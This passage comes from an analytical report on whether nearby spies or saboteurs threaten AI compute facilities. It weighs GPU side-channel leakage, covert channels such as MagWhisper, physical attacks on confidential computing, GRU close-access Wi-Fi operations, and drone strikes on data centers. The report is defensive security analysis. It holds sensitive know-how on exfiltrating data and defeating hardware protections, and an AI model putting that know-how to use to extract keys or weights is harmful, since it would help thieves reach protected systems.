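An attacker can search the same 2 million recordings for many weights, so stealing a model with a billion weights would not require a new set of recordings for each one. The computing is a bigger obstacle. Without knowing the other seven weights, an attacker might have to test up to 2^44 combinations, or about 18 trillion, for every weight. Even that figure depends on a degree of control over the inputs that may not be practical with a language model.

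If the target is an open model that a company has customized by changing a small share of the weights, theft takes less effort because the thief needs only the changes. This shortcut does not work against a secret frontier model. The researchers write that exploiting the far-field leakage is "not yet practical" and that metal shielding would solve the problem.

A model's inputs and outputs can also leak. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recorded signals from a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a playing card. Their system identified with 97.2 percent accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had produced. But the probe sat against the underside of the circuit board, and the researchers had fixed the processor's speed to get a stable signal. The attack threatens devices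 that strangers can touch, such as those in a clinic or kiosk, but it doesn't help someone outside a data center.

### From 6 meters to 300

If an operator controls 300 meters of ground around its GPUs, an attacker at the fence is at 50 times ModelSpy's working distance, and an antenna of the same size would receive 50², or 2,500, times less power. ModelSpy failed after the power halved once, between 5 and 7 meters, and a 2,500-fold drop is more than eleven halvings. This estimate also leaves out the metal server cases, the building's walls and the noise from other machines.

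An intelligence service could make up for distance by using an antenna too large for a backpack, but the required size grows quickly. The larger ModelSpy antenna was a panel 20 centimeters on a side. Collecting as much power at 300 meters as that panel does at 6 would require one about 10 meters on a side, which a service could hide in a warehouse but not in a parked van.

Averaging many recordings could help more. When a computer repeats the same work, a listener can line up the recordings and average them so that the random noise partly cancels out while the signal remains. In ideal conditions, averaging 2,500 recordings makes up for a 2,500-fold loss of signal power. ModelSpy's recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average, so 2,500 of them would take five minutes, and a training run repeats similar steps for weeks. This is the best technical reason not to treat 6 meters as a natural limit.

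But conditions at a compute facility are far from ideal. The listener has to know when each repetition begins, which is difficult when noise buries the signal. Steps in a training run also vary in length as chips heat up or wait for slower ones, and each step processes different data. Most importantly, the other GPUs are doing similar work at nearly the same moment, so their signals do not average away as random noise would. Zhan and colleagues separated the signals of two similar GPUs by tiny differences between their clocks, but separating one GPU from 100,000 would be much harder.

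L.J. Eads, a former Air Force analyst, put the range of some electronic collection at 30 to 50 miles. That is believable for an air base's radios and radars, which are designed to transmit strong signals, but the published experiments don't support a range close to that for emissions from chips.

### How much a slow leak can carry

Even a signal that reaches the fence has to carry enough information to be worth stealing. How long a theft takes depends on the speed of the channel.

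| | 1 bit per second | 1,000 bits per second | 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | About 4 minutes | About a quarter of a second | Almost no time |
| Page of notes (16,000 bits) | About 4.4 hours | 16 seconds | Almost no time |
| One terabyte of weights | About 254,000 years | About 254 years | About 2.2 hours |

The distance also limits the speed. Information theory sets a maximum rate for any noisy channel:

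C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. ModelSpy recorded a band 8 megahertz wide. If, for illustration, signal and noise were equally strong at 6 meters, the maximum rate would be 8 million bits per second, enough for a terabyte in about 12 days. At 300 meters, with a signal 2,500 times weaker and the same noise, it would be about 4,600 bits per second, and the terabyte would take about 55 years.

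These are ceilings for a transmitter designed to send the weights as efficiently as possible. A GPU leaks by accident, and its signal mixes traces of the weights with traces of everything else it is doing, so the real rate would be far lower. Whoever builds a planted transmitter, by contrast, can choose what it sends and how strongly. By the same calculation, physics does not rule out stealing weights from very close by, but doing so from across a field is much less plausible.

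Keys are a more realistic target. An attacker does not need every bit, since a computer can quickly try every combination of the last 40. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers used far-field signals to attack AES, the most widely used encryption standard. A key inside one busy server among thousands is much harder to steal than one in a single laboratory device, but it is small enough that the theft is conceivable. The thief would still need another way to reach whatever the key protects.

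### The rhythm of a training run

A spy who wants to know only whether a facility is training a model needs even less information. Each step of a large training run has a phase of heavy calculation, followed by a less intensive one in which the GPUs exchange results. The cycle repeats about once a second, and the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with it. Having more GPUs makes any single one harder to pick out but makes this shared pattern stronger.

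Researchers have studied the rhythm of power use mainly as a way to enforce future AI agreements, because an inspector could use it to check what a data center is doing without trusting its operator. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one H200. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. A spy would need to get inside the server to take the same measurement.

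Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect AI training. In their simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best of the eight hiding methods they tried concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter readings still revealed at least 87 percent of the runs.

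These results come from a computer model of a data center, which Kimpson and colleagues had no real measurements to check against. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also set off their detector. The simulated meter sits on the facility's own supply, where an inspector could install one with permission. A neighbor on the same grid would at best see faint effects of the load on the local voltage, a case the researchers did not test. Someone working for the utility would be much better placed to measure the load.

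An outside observer could more plausibly learn the timing of a large run than the contents of the model, because the timing takes very little data to convey and the signal comes from the whole building.

### Gladstone's redacted evidence

Harris and Harris (2025) go much further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a public study for the firm Gladstone AI. They assess it as "plausible" that some hostile states can take weights directly through TEMPEST and other side channels "under certain conditions". They acknowledge the usual argument that spying on emissions is too slow for weights and better suited to keys, but write that the technology may be far more advanced than most people realize. They redacted the passage where the evidence would appear.

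They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and former members of government hacking teams, so they may well have heard things that academic researchers have not. Governments guarded against these emissions for decades before Wim van Eck, a Dutch engineer, demonstrated the problem publicly in 1985, and they could plausibly be ahead of public research again.

The one example described as shareable is more modest. In a live demonstration, an attack reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. The attack involved neither model weights nor a large model, and academics have published roughly the same result.

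An outsider can reasonably conclude that people with access to sensitive information take the possibility seriously. The claim is about what states may be able to do, and the authors describe no case of anyone stealing weights this way. Readers cannot tell how far away the equipment would be, how fast it would work or how large a model it could handle. The "certain conditions" might include an antenna inside the building, in which case the claim would concern tenants and insiders more than neighbors. The redaction shows that the authors considered the material sensitive, but not that it is correct.

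The published physics does not fully settle what a government could collect from outside the fence. A government can build better receivers than a university, and it can place them closer or leave them running for years. But its antennas obey the same inverse-square law, and to collect a terabyte in a reasonable time it would need a channel thousands of times faster than the one in the 300-meter example. Claims that a government could do this are therefore easier to believe at a few meters than at a few hundred.

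Harris and Harris also have a stake in the answer, since they were arguing for a heavily secured national AI project. Their advice is sensible even if they are wrong about weights. They recommend shielding, control zones around sensitive equipment, and optical fiber instead of copper cable. They also want intelligence agencies involved from the design stage, because some of these defenses are hard to add later. Shielding works against any listener, including those a land restriction would not stop.

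### Wireless devices and cables

Some signals around a compute facility come from devices that are designed to transmit, such as phones, wireless cameras or a forgotten printer. Their radio signals are strong and structured enough for other machines to decode, so they are much easier to receive from outside than the accidental emissions of a GPU. Encryption can hide the content of the messages, but it usually does not hide that a device is there or when it is active. Someone outside may be able to recognize the same phone arriving each morning.

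An attacker outside the fence can also break in through a wireless device if it connects to an important network. An operator can address most of these risks without acquiring more land by banning personal devices near important servers, searching for unauthorized transmitters and using cables for anything sensitive. These measures depend on staff following the rules every day, since an attacker who waits nearby can exploit a single lapse.

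Cables between sites are a more serious weakness because they are fast enough to carry model weights. Connections between large data centers usually carry far more than a gigabit per second. Someone who reaches an optical fiber can divert a little of the light and copy the traffic while the link keeps working. Companies often lease "dark fiber", which carries no one else's traffic, and may assume it is private. Harris and Harris report that former government hackers consider even these lines highly vulnerable to methods that are not public. Fear of cable tapping was also part of the dispute over China's plans for a new embassy in London.

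Strong encryption makes the copied data unreadable without the key. A slow leak could matter most here, because a spy who used it to steal the key could decrypt a recording of the traffic and get the weights without sending them through the slow channel. This works only if the weights cross the recorded cable and the spy finds the right key among many. The operator can also change keys often, so that a stolen one unlocks only a small part of the traffic.

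Encryption does not hide the amount or timing of the traffic. Alhalawani and colleagues describe Whisper Leak, an attack by McDonald and Bar Or that infers the topic of a conversation with a language model from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. On a link between two training sites, similar patterns could show when a training run starts and stops and roughly how much data the sites exchange. Operators can disguise these patterns by filling the gaps with meaningless data, though this uses some of the link's capacity.

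A neighbor has no special advantage in tapping a cable, because the stretch beside the facility is probably among the better guarded parts of its route.

### Watching and listening to people

Spies outside a facility may learn more from its people than from its machines. Harris and Harris think that listening devices are easiest to use in dense cities, where a spy can hide the equipment among ordinary activity. Former intelligence and special operations professionals told them that the simplest solution is to build new facilities far from populated areas.

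Even a modest distance makes eavesdropping with microphones much harder, as do windowless walls. These protections matter more for research offices than for compute facilities, because most people at a data center are technicians and guards, who may know a lot about the building but little about how the model works. Researchers often work in another city, so a spy looking for algorithmic insights would learn more by renting an office near them.

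A neighbor of the data center can watch staff and deliveries come and go without special equipment. Encryption and shielding don't prevent this, but a solid screen on the fence and a covered loading bay would hide much of it.

### What anyone can already see

A foreign government can learn much of the rest without anyone nearby. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could check on each other, rates satellites as a highly feasible way to spot data centers and power plants under construction. Thermal images may also show whether a data center is in use, because chips that run all day keep the building in a narrow temperature range. One commercial thermal satellite, HotSat-2, takes images day and night at 3.5-meter resolution, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

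In satellite images, an AI data center probably looks like any other data center, and may even look like a factory. Small sites are also easy to miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses a program for finding data centers in satellite images, and all four of the sites it missed used less than 10 megawatts. Drones and aircraft can resolve details of a few centimeters and view a building from the side, but they must fly with permission or in secret. Electricity records can also help identify a data center because, unlike most commercial buildings, it draws a high, steady load day and night.

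Large sites are much harder to hide. Colossus 2, the biggest operating data center in the United States, had about 770,000 GPUs in July 2026 and needed nearly a gigawatt of power, which it gets from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to track the plant's pollution as it ramped up, and found far more than its permit would suggest. Each pixel of the instrument covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, which is too coarse to pick out a single building but could still show roughly when the power came on.

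Companies and public agencies publish a good deal of information about data centers. Owners announce new sites to attract investors and apply for permits that anyone may read, often before construction starts. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) maps AI data centers from company disclosures, energy databases, satellite images and planning documents, and an analyst in Beijing can do the same from a desk.

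An observer near a facility adds little to what a foreign government can otherwise find out about its location, size or opening date. But the observer can see details that satellites miss, such as the faces of staff, the labels on crates and what happens between satellite passes.

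## Whether better network security brings spies closer

A foreign intelligence service that can take a company's files over the internet has little reason to send anyone to the site. If the company then secures its network, the service may look for another way in, and some of those require people or equipment nearby. This displacement argument could reconcile two of the three positions: hackers would be the main concern for companies with ordinary security, and neighbors would become a concern as security improves. But a service shut out of the network has options other than a building next door, and some may be cheaper.

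### Comparing the costs

An attacker choosing between routes can compare what a success is likely to cost by each one:

expected cost of a success = (c + qL) / p

Here c is the cost of one attempt, q is the chance that the attempt exposes the attacker, L is the loss from exposure (arrests, diplomatic trouble, lost chances to try again), and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Dividing by p accounts for failures, since an attack that works one time in five takes five attempts on average. The formula treats attempts as independent, but guards who have caught one team will be watching for the next, so it understates the cost of physical spying.

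All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Remote hacking | Insider | Spying from nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt (c) | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss from exposure (qL) | About zero | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| **Expected cost of a success** | **$1 million** | **$5 million** | **$12 million** |
| After the company secures its network | $20 million | $5 million | $12 million |
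| After it also tightens controls on staff | $20 million | $20 million | $12 million |

In this example, hacking is at first by far the cheapest route. When the company secures its network, a hacker's chance of success falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, and the attacker turns to an insider. Spying from nearby becomes the cheapest route only after the company also cuts an insider's chance of success from 20 percent to 5 percent. With other numbers, the attacker could turn to nearby spying before trying an insider, but anyone who claims this has to argue for those numbers, because it does not follow from the network being secure.

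Spying from nearby costs $12 million in every row. Better network security removes cheaper alternatives without making nearby spies any more capable, and many attackers will give up when those alternatives are gone. An attacker who values the model at $3 million would hack an unprotected company but leave a protected one alone. The few who resort to spying from nearby will be those who want the model very badly, which in practice means states.

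The routes also overlap, because a spy who gets in through a nearby wireless link usually still has to move through the company's network to reach anything valuable. Stronger logins on the internet side don't make that spy's work harder, but stronger protection inside the network does, as well as a remote spy's. The shift from remote to nearby spying should therefore be greatest at companies that secure their internet logins but neglect the rest of their network.

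### Physical measures in RAND's levels

In the example, the company made hacking 20 times as expensive, but the attacker's cost rose only fivefold because an insider was available for $5 million. RAND likewise says that more investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Its example is a forgotten, badly protected copy of the weights, which a thief can steal however well the company guards the main one.

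For this reason, RAND's security levels add physical measures alongside network ones. SL3 adds sweeps and requires a data center to be guarded or locked at all times. SL4 requires the company to defend against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, isolate the servers that store the weights, and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5, the storage network has no connection to the outside world, and the advanced side-channel defenses include time delays as well as noise. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

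Companies probably won't climb these levels evenly, which could give a nearby spy an easy way around their network defenses. They can change login rules in weeks, but shielding and controlled zones are much easier to include before a facility is built. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to turn RAND's top level into detailed requirements, starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because companies have to plan those years ahead. It lists 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029.

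Remote attacks may also remain possible however good network security gets. RAND wrote in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company that sells access to its model has to keep some copies connected, and RAND's SL5 design exempts production copies from full isolation. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, the most capable intelligence services, which have the most to gain from a site near the facility, can keep hacking from home.

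### What AI companies have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the security of the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is an outsider's estimate, and companies do not publish the details needed to check it. If it is about right, these companies can probably stop criminal gangs and most insiders acting alone, but not a state's intelligence service. A state would then still have workable remote routes, and displacement would so far have affected criminals more than spies.

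The companies' plans do not suggest a quick change. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on their safety commitments, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, and only for AI that had almost replaced humans in AI research.

A recent failure at one of these companies also involved a person's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day Anthropic released it to a limited set of users. The group used access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, so it did not need to be near a data center.

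### The car outside the chemical weapons watchdog

The best evidence for displacement comes from Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. In October 2018, American prosecutors charged seven of its officers with hacking anti-doping agencies, sports federations and other targets. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the officers first worked from Russia, using deceptive emails and fake websites. When this yielded no passwords, or only accounts without enough access, a second group traveled to the targets, as the displacement argument predicts, and broke in through Wi-Fi. They then handed the access to colleagues in Russia.

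The traveling officers mostly targeted people away from their offices. In Rio de Janeiro during the August 2016 Olympics, they obtained an official's login to a database of athletes' medical information. The next month, in Lausanne, Switzerland, they compromised the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting an anti-doping conference, and through it the laptop of a senior Canadian official. Other officers used the stolen login to get into the Canadian agency's network in Canada. So a close-access operation, which needs people or equipment physically near the target, succeeded against an organization whose offices were an ocean away.

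In April 2018, four Russian intelligence officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it at a Marriott hotel in The Hague. The hotel is next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that investigates the use of such weapons. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) describes Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the trunk and an antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running when Dutch military intelligence stepped in on April 13. The Dutch sent the officers home the same day, without the equipment.

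The indictment's claims are accusations, but the equipment supports part of them. Data on at least one device showed that it had connected to the Canadian official's hotel network in Switzerland on the dates of that intrusion, and to a hotel network in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. The Hague case shows that the GRU was willing to operate near its target, but the anti-doping cases are better evidence of why, because the prosecutors do not say that remote hacking had failed against the OPCW in particular.

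The operation also shows the risk of sending officers close to a target. The Dutch government deliberately exposed the officers, and *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), a Dutch Ministry of Defence letter to parliament, explains that this would hamper their future work abroad. The letter also says that states are shifting increasingly toward digital espionage. Both statements fit the table's assumption that exposure is a large part of the downside of physical spying and a small part of the downside of hacking.

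None of these targets was protected like a leading compute facility. The GRU team could work from a car in a hotel parking lot for a few days because the OPCW's Wi-Fi reached that far. If an operator allows no wireless access to its important systems, such a team can't connect to them this way.

### The Nearest Neighbor attack

Four years after The Hague, GRU hackers found a way to use a nearby building without going there. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they hacked an organization in Washington, D.C., that worked on Ukraine. Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) describe the intrusion in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*. Their security firm, Volexity, investigated it in 2022.

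The hackers guessed the passwords of three employees but could not use them over the internet, because the organization's public services required a second proof of identity. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) explains that the office Wi-Fi required only a password. To use it, the hackers needed a radio within range, and they were thousands of miles away. So they broke into an organization across the street, found a computer there with both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter, and used it to join the victim's network. They had also compromised a third organization in the area.

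Volexity thought it had dealt with the intrusion, but a month later the hackers returned through the guest Wi-Fi. The victim believed this network was completely separate from its main one, but one machine was accessible from both. Volexity could not at first say who was responsible. It became confident in 2024, when Microsoft published details of a tool and linked it to the Russian group known as APT28 or Fancy Bear.

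People who worry about proximity can point out that the passwords, which were useless from Russia, worked from across the street. As the displacement argument predicts, better security against attacks over the internet had pushed the attack into the neighborhood, where the victim had not thought to defend itself.

Those who emphasize hacking can point out that no Russian had to be in Washington. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* quotes Volexity as saying that the method has "all the benefits of being in close physical proximity" without the risk of arrest. The neighbors were also victims, and checking who owned their buildings would have revealed nothing. Requiring a second proof of identity on the Wi-Fi, an ordinary network security measure, would have stopped the first break-in.

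TechSpot calls the method an evolution of the one that Dutch officials exposed in The Hague. In terms of the formula, the GRU kept most of the benefit of being nearby and cut qL to almost nothing. This is a problem for the simplest version of the displacement argument, because even if a more secure network makes a nearby position more valuable, a spy can sometimes occupy that position by hacking whoever is already there. A foreign service therefore has less reason to set up nearby itself when the neighbors are poorly defended.

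### What an air gap leaves open

The most thorough way to secure a network is to disconnect it. An air gap removes the routes that the hackers used in Washington, but something already inside could still signal to a nearby receiver through a covert channel, a hidden way of sending data out.

*Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, a paper by Xiao, Feng and Han for the 2026 INFOCOM networking conference, demonstrated a channel of this kind called MagWhisper. A GPU draws a large current, which produces a magnetic field around its power cable. Software planted on the machine makes the GPU alternate between calculating and reading memory at one of two rates, so the field fluctuates at one frequency for a 0 and another for a 1. A magnetic sensor costing about $3 picks up the fluctuations.

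On three consumer GPUs, MagWhisper sent more than 130 bits per second, with 1.2 to 3 percent of the bits wrong. The sensor's standard distance was 10 centimeters. At 35 centimeters, the farthest distance tested, the error rate was 5.5 percent. The signal also went through a 25-centimeter concrete wall into the next room, and out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. In both of those tests, error correction cut the error rate to below 0.1 percent but reduced the speed to 41 bits per second.

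The short range follows from the physics. The field around a long straight wire is

B = μ₀I / (2πr)

where I is the current, r is the distance from the wire and μ₀ is a constant. By this formula the field at 100 meters is a thousandth of the field at 10 centimeters. In a real cable the current flows out along one wire and back along another, so the two fields partly cancel and the total falls off even faster. The researchers measured background fluctuations of up to 4 microtesla just 30 centimeters from an idle machine, and a sensor at the fence would have to find a far weaker signal in noise of that kind.

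The same planted software also changes the GPU's radio emissions. With a directional antenna, the researchers received 133 bits per second from 14 meters away, with an error rate below 0.7 percent. That is more than twice the working distance of ModelSpy, which only picks up emissions, because here the software uses the GPU to transmit data. But this version works only on unshielded machines.

At 133 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about two seconds, and sending a terabyte of weights takes about 1,900 years. A spy could also accept a slower rate to receive the signal from farther away. At 300 meters the radio signal would be about 460 times weaker than at 14 meters, and if the transmission slowed down in proportion, the key would take about 15 minutes. That is a best case, with open air and a single GPU, and nobody has shown it working. Still, it is the most plausible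 way for someone beyond the fence to benefit from an air gap, and shielding the room would prevent it.

Somebody first has to get the software onto a machine that has no network connection. That takes an insider, a tampered part or an infected update that a technician carries in. MagWhisper's software needs only an ordinary user's privileges, which makes the job easier once someone is inside. But an insider who can install it can often carry a key out on paper instead. The channel is most useful to a spy who got tampered equipment or software into the building but has nobody there to bring the results out. Even then, the magnetic version needs a sensor in the same room or just behind the wall. A technician or a colocation tenant could put one there, but a neighbor could not.

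### Hands on the server

Confidential computing uses chip features to keep data encrypted while a computer is working on it, so even the company running the machine cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it protects model weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. The hardware also produces a signed statement of what software it has loaded, which a customer can check before sending it anything secret. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, and RAND includes it at SL4.

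In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat the protection on processors if the attacker can touch the server. All three use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM work on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail works on the current type. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also use TEE.fail to extract the keys that sign the statements, and then use those keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs. A few minutes at one server could therefore help an attacker deceive customers who check remotely.

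The weakness arises because the processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so someone who watches the encrypted traffic can look for repeats and work out what they stand for. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an earlier Intel design for consumer machines varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Chipmakers gave up that protection for speed, and restoring it would take new hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that protecting the link to the GPU adds an overhead of under 7 percent for a small language model and close to zero for a larger one.

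Intel's response, in *TEE.fail* (2025), was that the product is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, agrees and says that customers still have to trust whoever physically hosts the machine. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these features are supposed to handle. Schneier's argument is stronger for a developer renting servers from a landlord it does not trust, since the landlord has both the access and the time to carry out an attack. For a developer in its own guarded building, the chipmakers' assumption is reasonable as long as the guards and the vetting are good.

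An outsider would have to be very skilled to carry out TEE.fail, a physical attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the attack's cost at $1,000 and the time at 15 minutes, though Schneier quotes an account that puts the time at three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which a burglar would lack but a malicious administrator already has. According to the forum post, an outsider would also have to get past armed guards and fingerprint readers, install the device on a running system and come back for the data. This would be much easier for a technician who is already there to replace memory.

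### Who gains most from a hardened network

As network security improves, the people who work at a facility gain the most value to spies. Someone with authorized access can install software that an air gap would otherwise keep out, or attach a device that defeats confidential computing. In April 2026, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach an unreleased model. Each improvement in network security leaves fewer ways to get in without involving such a person, so foreign intelligence services have reason to spend more on recruiting one.

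The second way to get close is through the building, where a tenant or cleaner in the next room can hold a receiver within centimeters or meters of a machine, the range at which covert channels have worked. But most of these channels still need help from someone with access to the target's equipment, and a developer that occupies the whole building can keep other tenants out.

Better network security adds the least value to spying from the neighborhood, at least around the compute facility itself. Wi-Fi is the only proven route from there, and an operator can remove or secure it. Stealing a key by radio from beyond the fence is conceivable if the halls are unshielded and someone has already planted the necessary software. The neighborhood would matter much more at a company that had secured its network and vetted its staff thoroughly but had skipped the shielding, as in the last row of the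 table.

Algorithmic insights are different because researchers carry them out of the building. The GRU's trips to Rio and Lausanne show that a capable service will travel to reach people away from their offices. Better network security probably does bring spies who want these insights closer to the researchers, though not to the GPUs.

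## Whether sabotage needs a neighbor

A saboteur does not need to get data out of a compute facility, so the faint signals and slow channels that limit a spy outside the fence do not limit sabotage. Destroying the building requires getting a person or a weapon to it, but an attacker who only wants to stop the work may be able to do so through the power supply, perhaps from another country. There is also more evidence about sabotage than about spying from nearby. In June 2025, Ukraine and Israel each attacked military targets from inside enemy territory, and in March 2026 drones hit commercial data centers in the Gulf.

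### Ukraine's warehouse in Chelyabinsk

On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks at four Russian air bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky put the number of drones at 117, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian warehouse reportedly storing Ukrainian drones raided by security forces* (2025). *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence*, an account by the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), which ran the operation, puts it at 150. Ukrainian damage figures also conflict. The SBU claims to have destroyed 41 aircraft, but The Kyiv Independent's *'We went to hell and back to achieve this result'* cites the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, as saying that 13 to 21 heavy bombers were destroyed and another 41 damaged.

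The SBU prepared the attack in Chelyabinsk, a city near the Ural Mountains, where it set up a logistics company as a front, rented an office and warehouses, and bought five trucks. Its hired drivers also carried ordinary cargo, which made the company look genuine. The Kyiv Independent reports that the SBU used the premises for a year and a half, a block from the regional headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

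These premises were far from the targets. Mediazona (2025), an independent Russian outlet, reported that one driver took his load about a thousand miles, from Chelyabinsk to the Ivanovo region. Maliuk said the drivers did not know what they were carrying. The SBU had first planned to launch from secluded areas near the airfields, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Forces News. The planners would not necessarily have owned those sites, and they ended up using trucks.

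The trucks had to carry dangerous cargo over long distances. Mediazona also reported that one truck, apparently part of the same operation, burned on a highway in Russia's Far East after something exploded in its trailer. A private site next to each base would have avoided the long drives, but Ukraine would have needed four, each exposed to curious neighbors and base security for as long as Ukraine held it.

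Russian security forces raided a warehouse in Chelyabinsk on the evening of the attack and reportedly detained its owners. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, police also began searching trucks on a large scale. Russia then moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases. An operator can't move a data center that way, so an attacker can spend years preparing to attack it.

People who worry about property near sensitive sites, including Feith, often cite Spiderweb. It is good evidence that a hostile service can hide weapons in ordinary commercial premises deep inside a country, but not that saboteurs benefit from owning land next to their target. The SBU owned no such land, and its trucks needed to be close only briefly.

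### Israel's agents in Iran

Israel's operation began less than two weeks later and relied more on premises near the targets. Ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that about 70 commandos attacked Iranian air defenses and missile launchers before dawn on June 13. This helped Israeli aircraft bomb Iran without losing a plane. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had planned the attack for more than a year. Front companies shipped equipment into Iran through legal border crossings, and truck drivers carried weapon parts without knowing it. Agents in Iran then stored the equipment until the commandos needed it. Mossad veterans said such equipment can stay in safe houses for years.

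An Israeli official said agents had set up a drone base near Tehran before the war, according to Ynetnews' *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*. Iranian state media showed a three-story building in Shahr-e Rey, in southern Tehran, where they said agents had been making drones and explosives. Al Jazeera's *How Israel launched attacks from inside Iran to sow chaos during war* also describes pickup trucks that Iranian authorities said could bring drones close to their targets. Police found a workshop in a house in Rey, possibly the same building, after a tip about suspicious people there, according to Report.az's *Israeli drone assembly facility discovered in Iran's north* (2025).

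It is unclear whether the agents owned or rented any of these buildings. Both governments also had reasons to shape their accounts. Israeli officials were describing a success, and Iranian television showed suspects confessing with their hands bound and their eyes covered. But both sides agree that agents kept weapons inside Iran before using them. Iran also set up roadblocks and searched pickup trucks, which suggests that it took the threat from vehicles seriously.

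Senior Israeli officials told ProPublica that the agents who attacked Iran's air defenses were all Iranians or citizens of third countries, so Iran would not have found them by looking for Israeli landowners. A local recruit can rent a house without attracting the attention a foreign buyer would, and can park near a target without owning or renting property. In 2020, the Mossad killed one of Iran's top nuclear physicists with a remotely operated gun in a vehicle parked by the road near his weekend house.

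Israel's operation gives somewhat more reason to worry about nearby property than Ukraine's does, because its drone base was at least in the same region as its targets. But in both operations the attackers needed somewhere to keep equipment and a way to bring it close, and neither operation is known to have depended on owning land next to a target.

### Drones over the Gulf

Drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in the first days of a war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, according to Fortune (2026). Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that nearby drones disrupted AWS services in Bahrain again three weeks later,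 although AWS did not confirm a direct hit.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS warned at the start that repairs would take a long time. They took longer than six months. In September, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. In the Emirates, AWS had given up on restoring data that customers kept only in one of its three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying what they could still reach. A company training a model could protect its saved weights in the same way, but it would also have to find somewhere else to run them, and replacing a large number of AI chips at short notice would be much harder than copying a file.

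Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The reports do not give a launch site. If the drones came from Iranian territory, they crossed the Persian Gulf, so who owned the land around the data centers made no difference.

An ocean separates most American compute facilities from the countries most likely to attack them. China could reach them with long-range missiles, but only by openly attacking the American mainland. To use small drones instead, it would first have to get them into the United States or buy them there, and then store them. The distance therefore makes a hidden base inside the country valuable, which is the best reason to take Spiderweb seriously as a precedent for data centers, but that base could be a day's drive from the target.

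### The arson in Berlin

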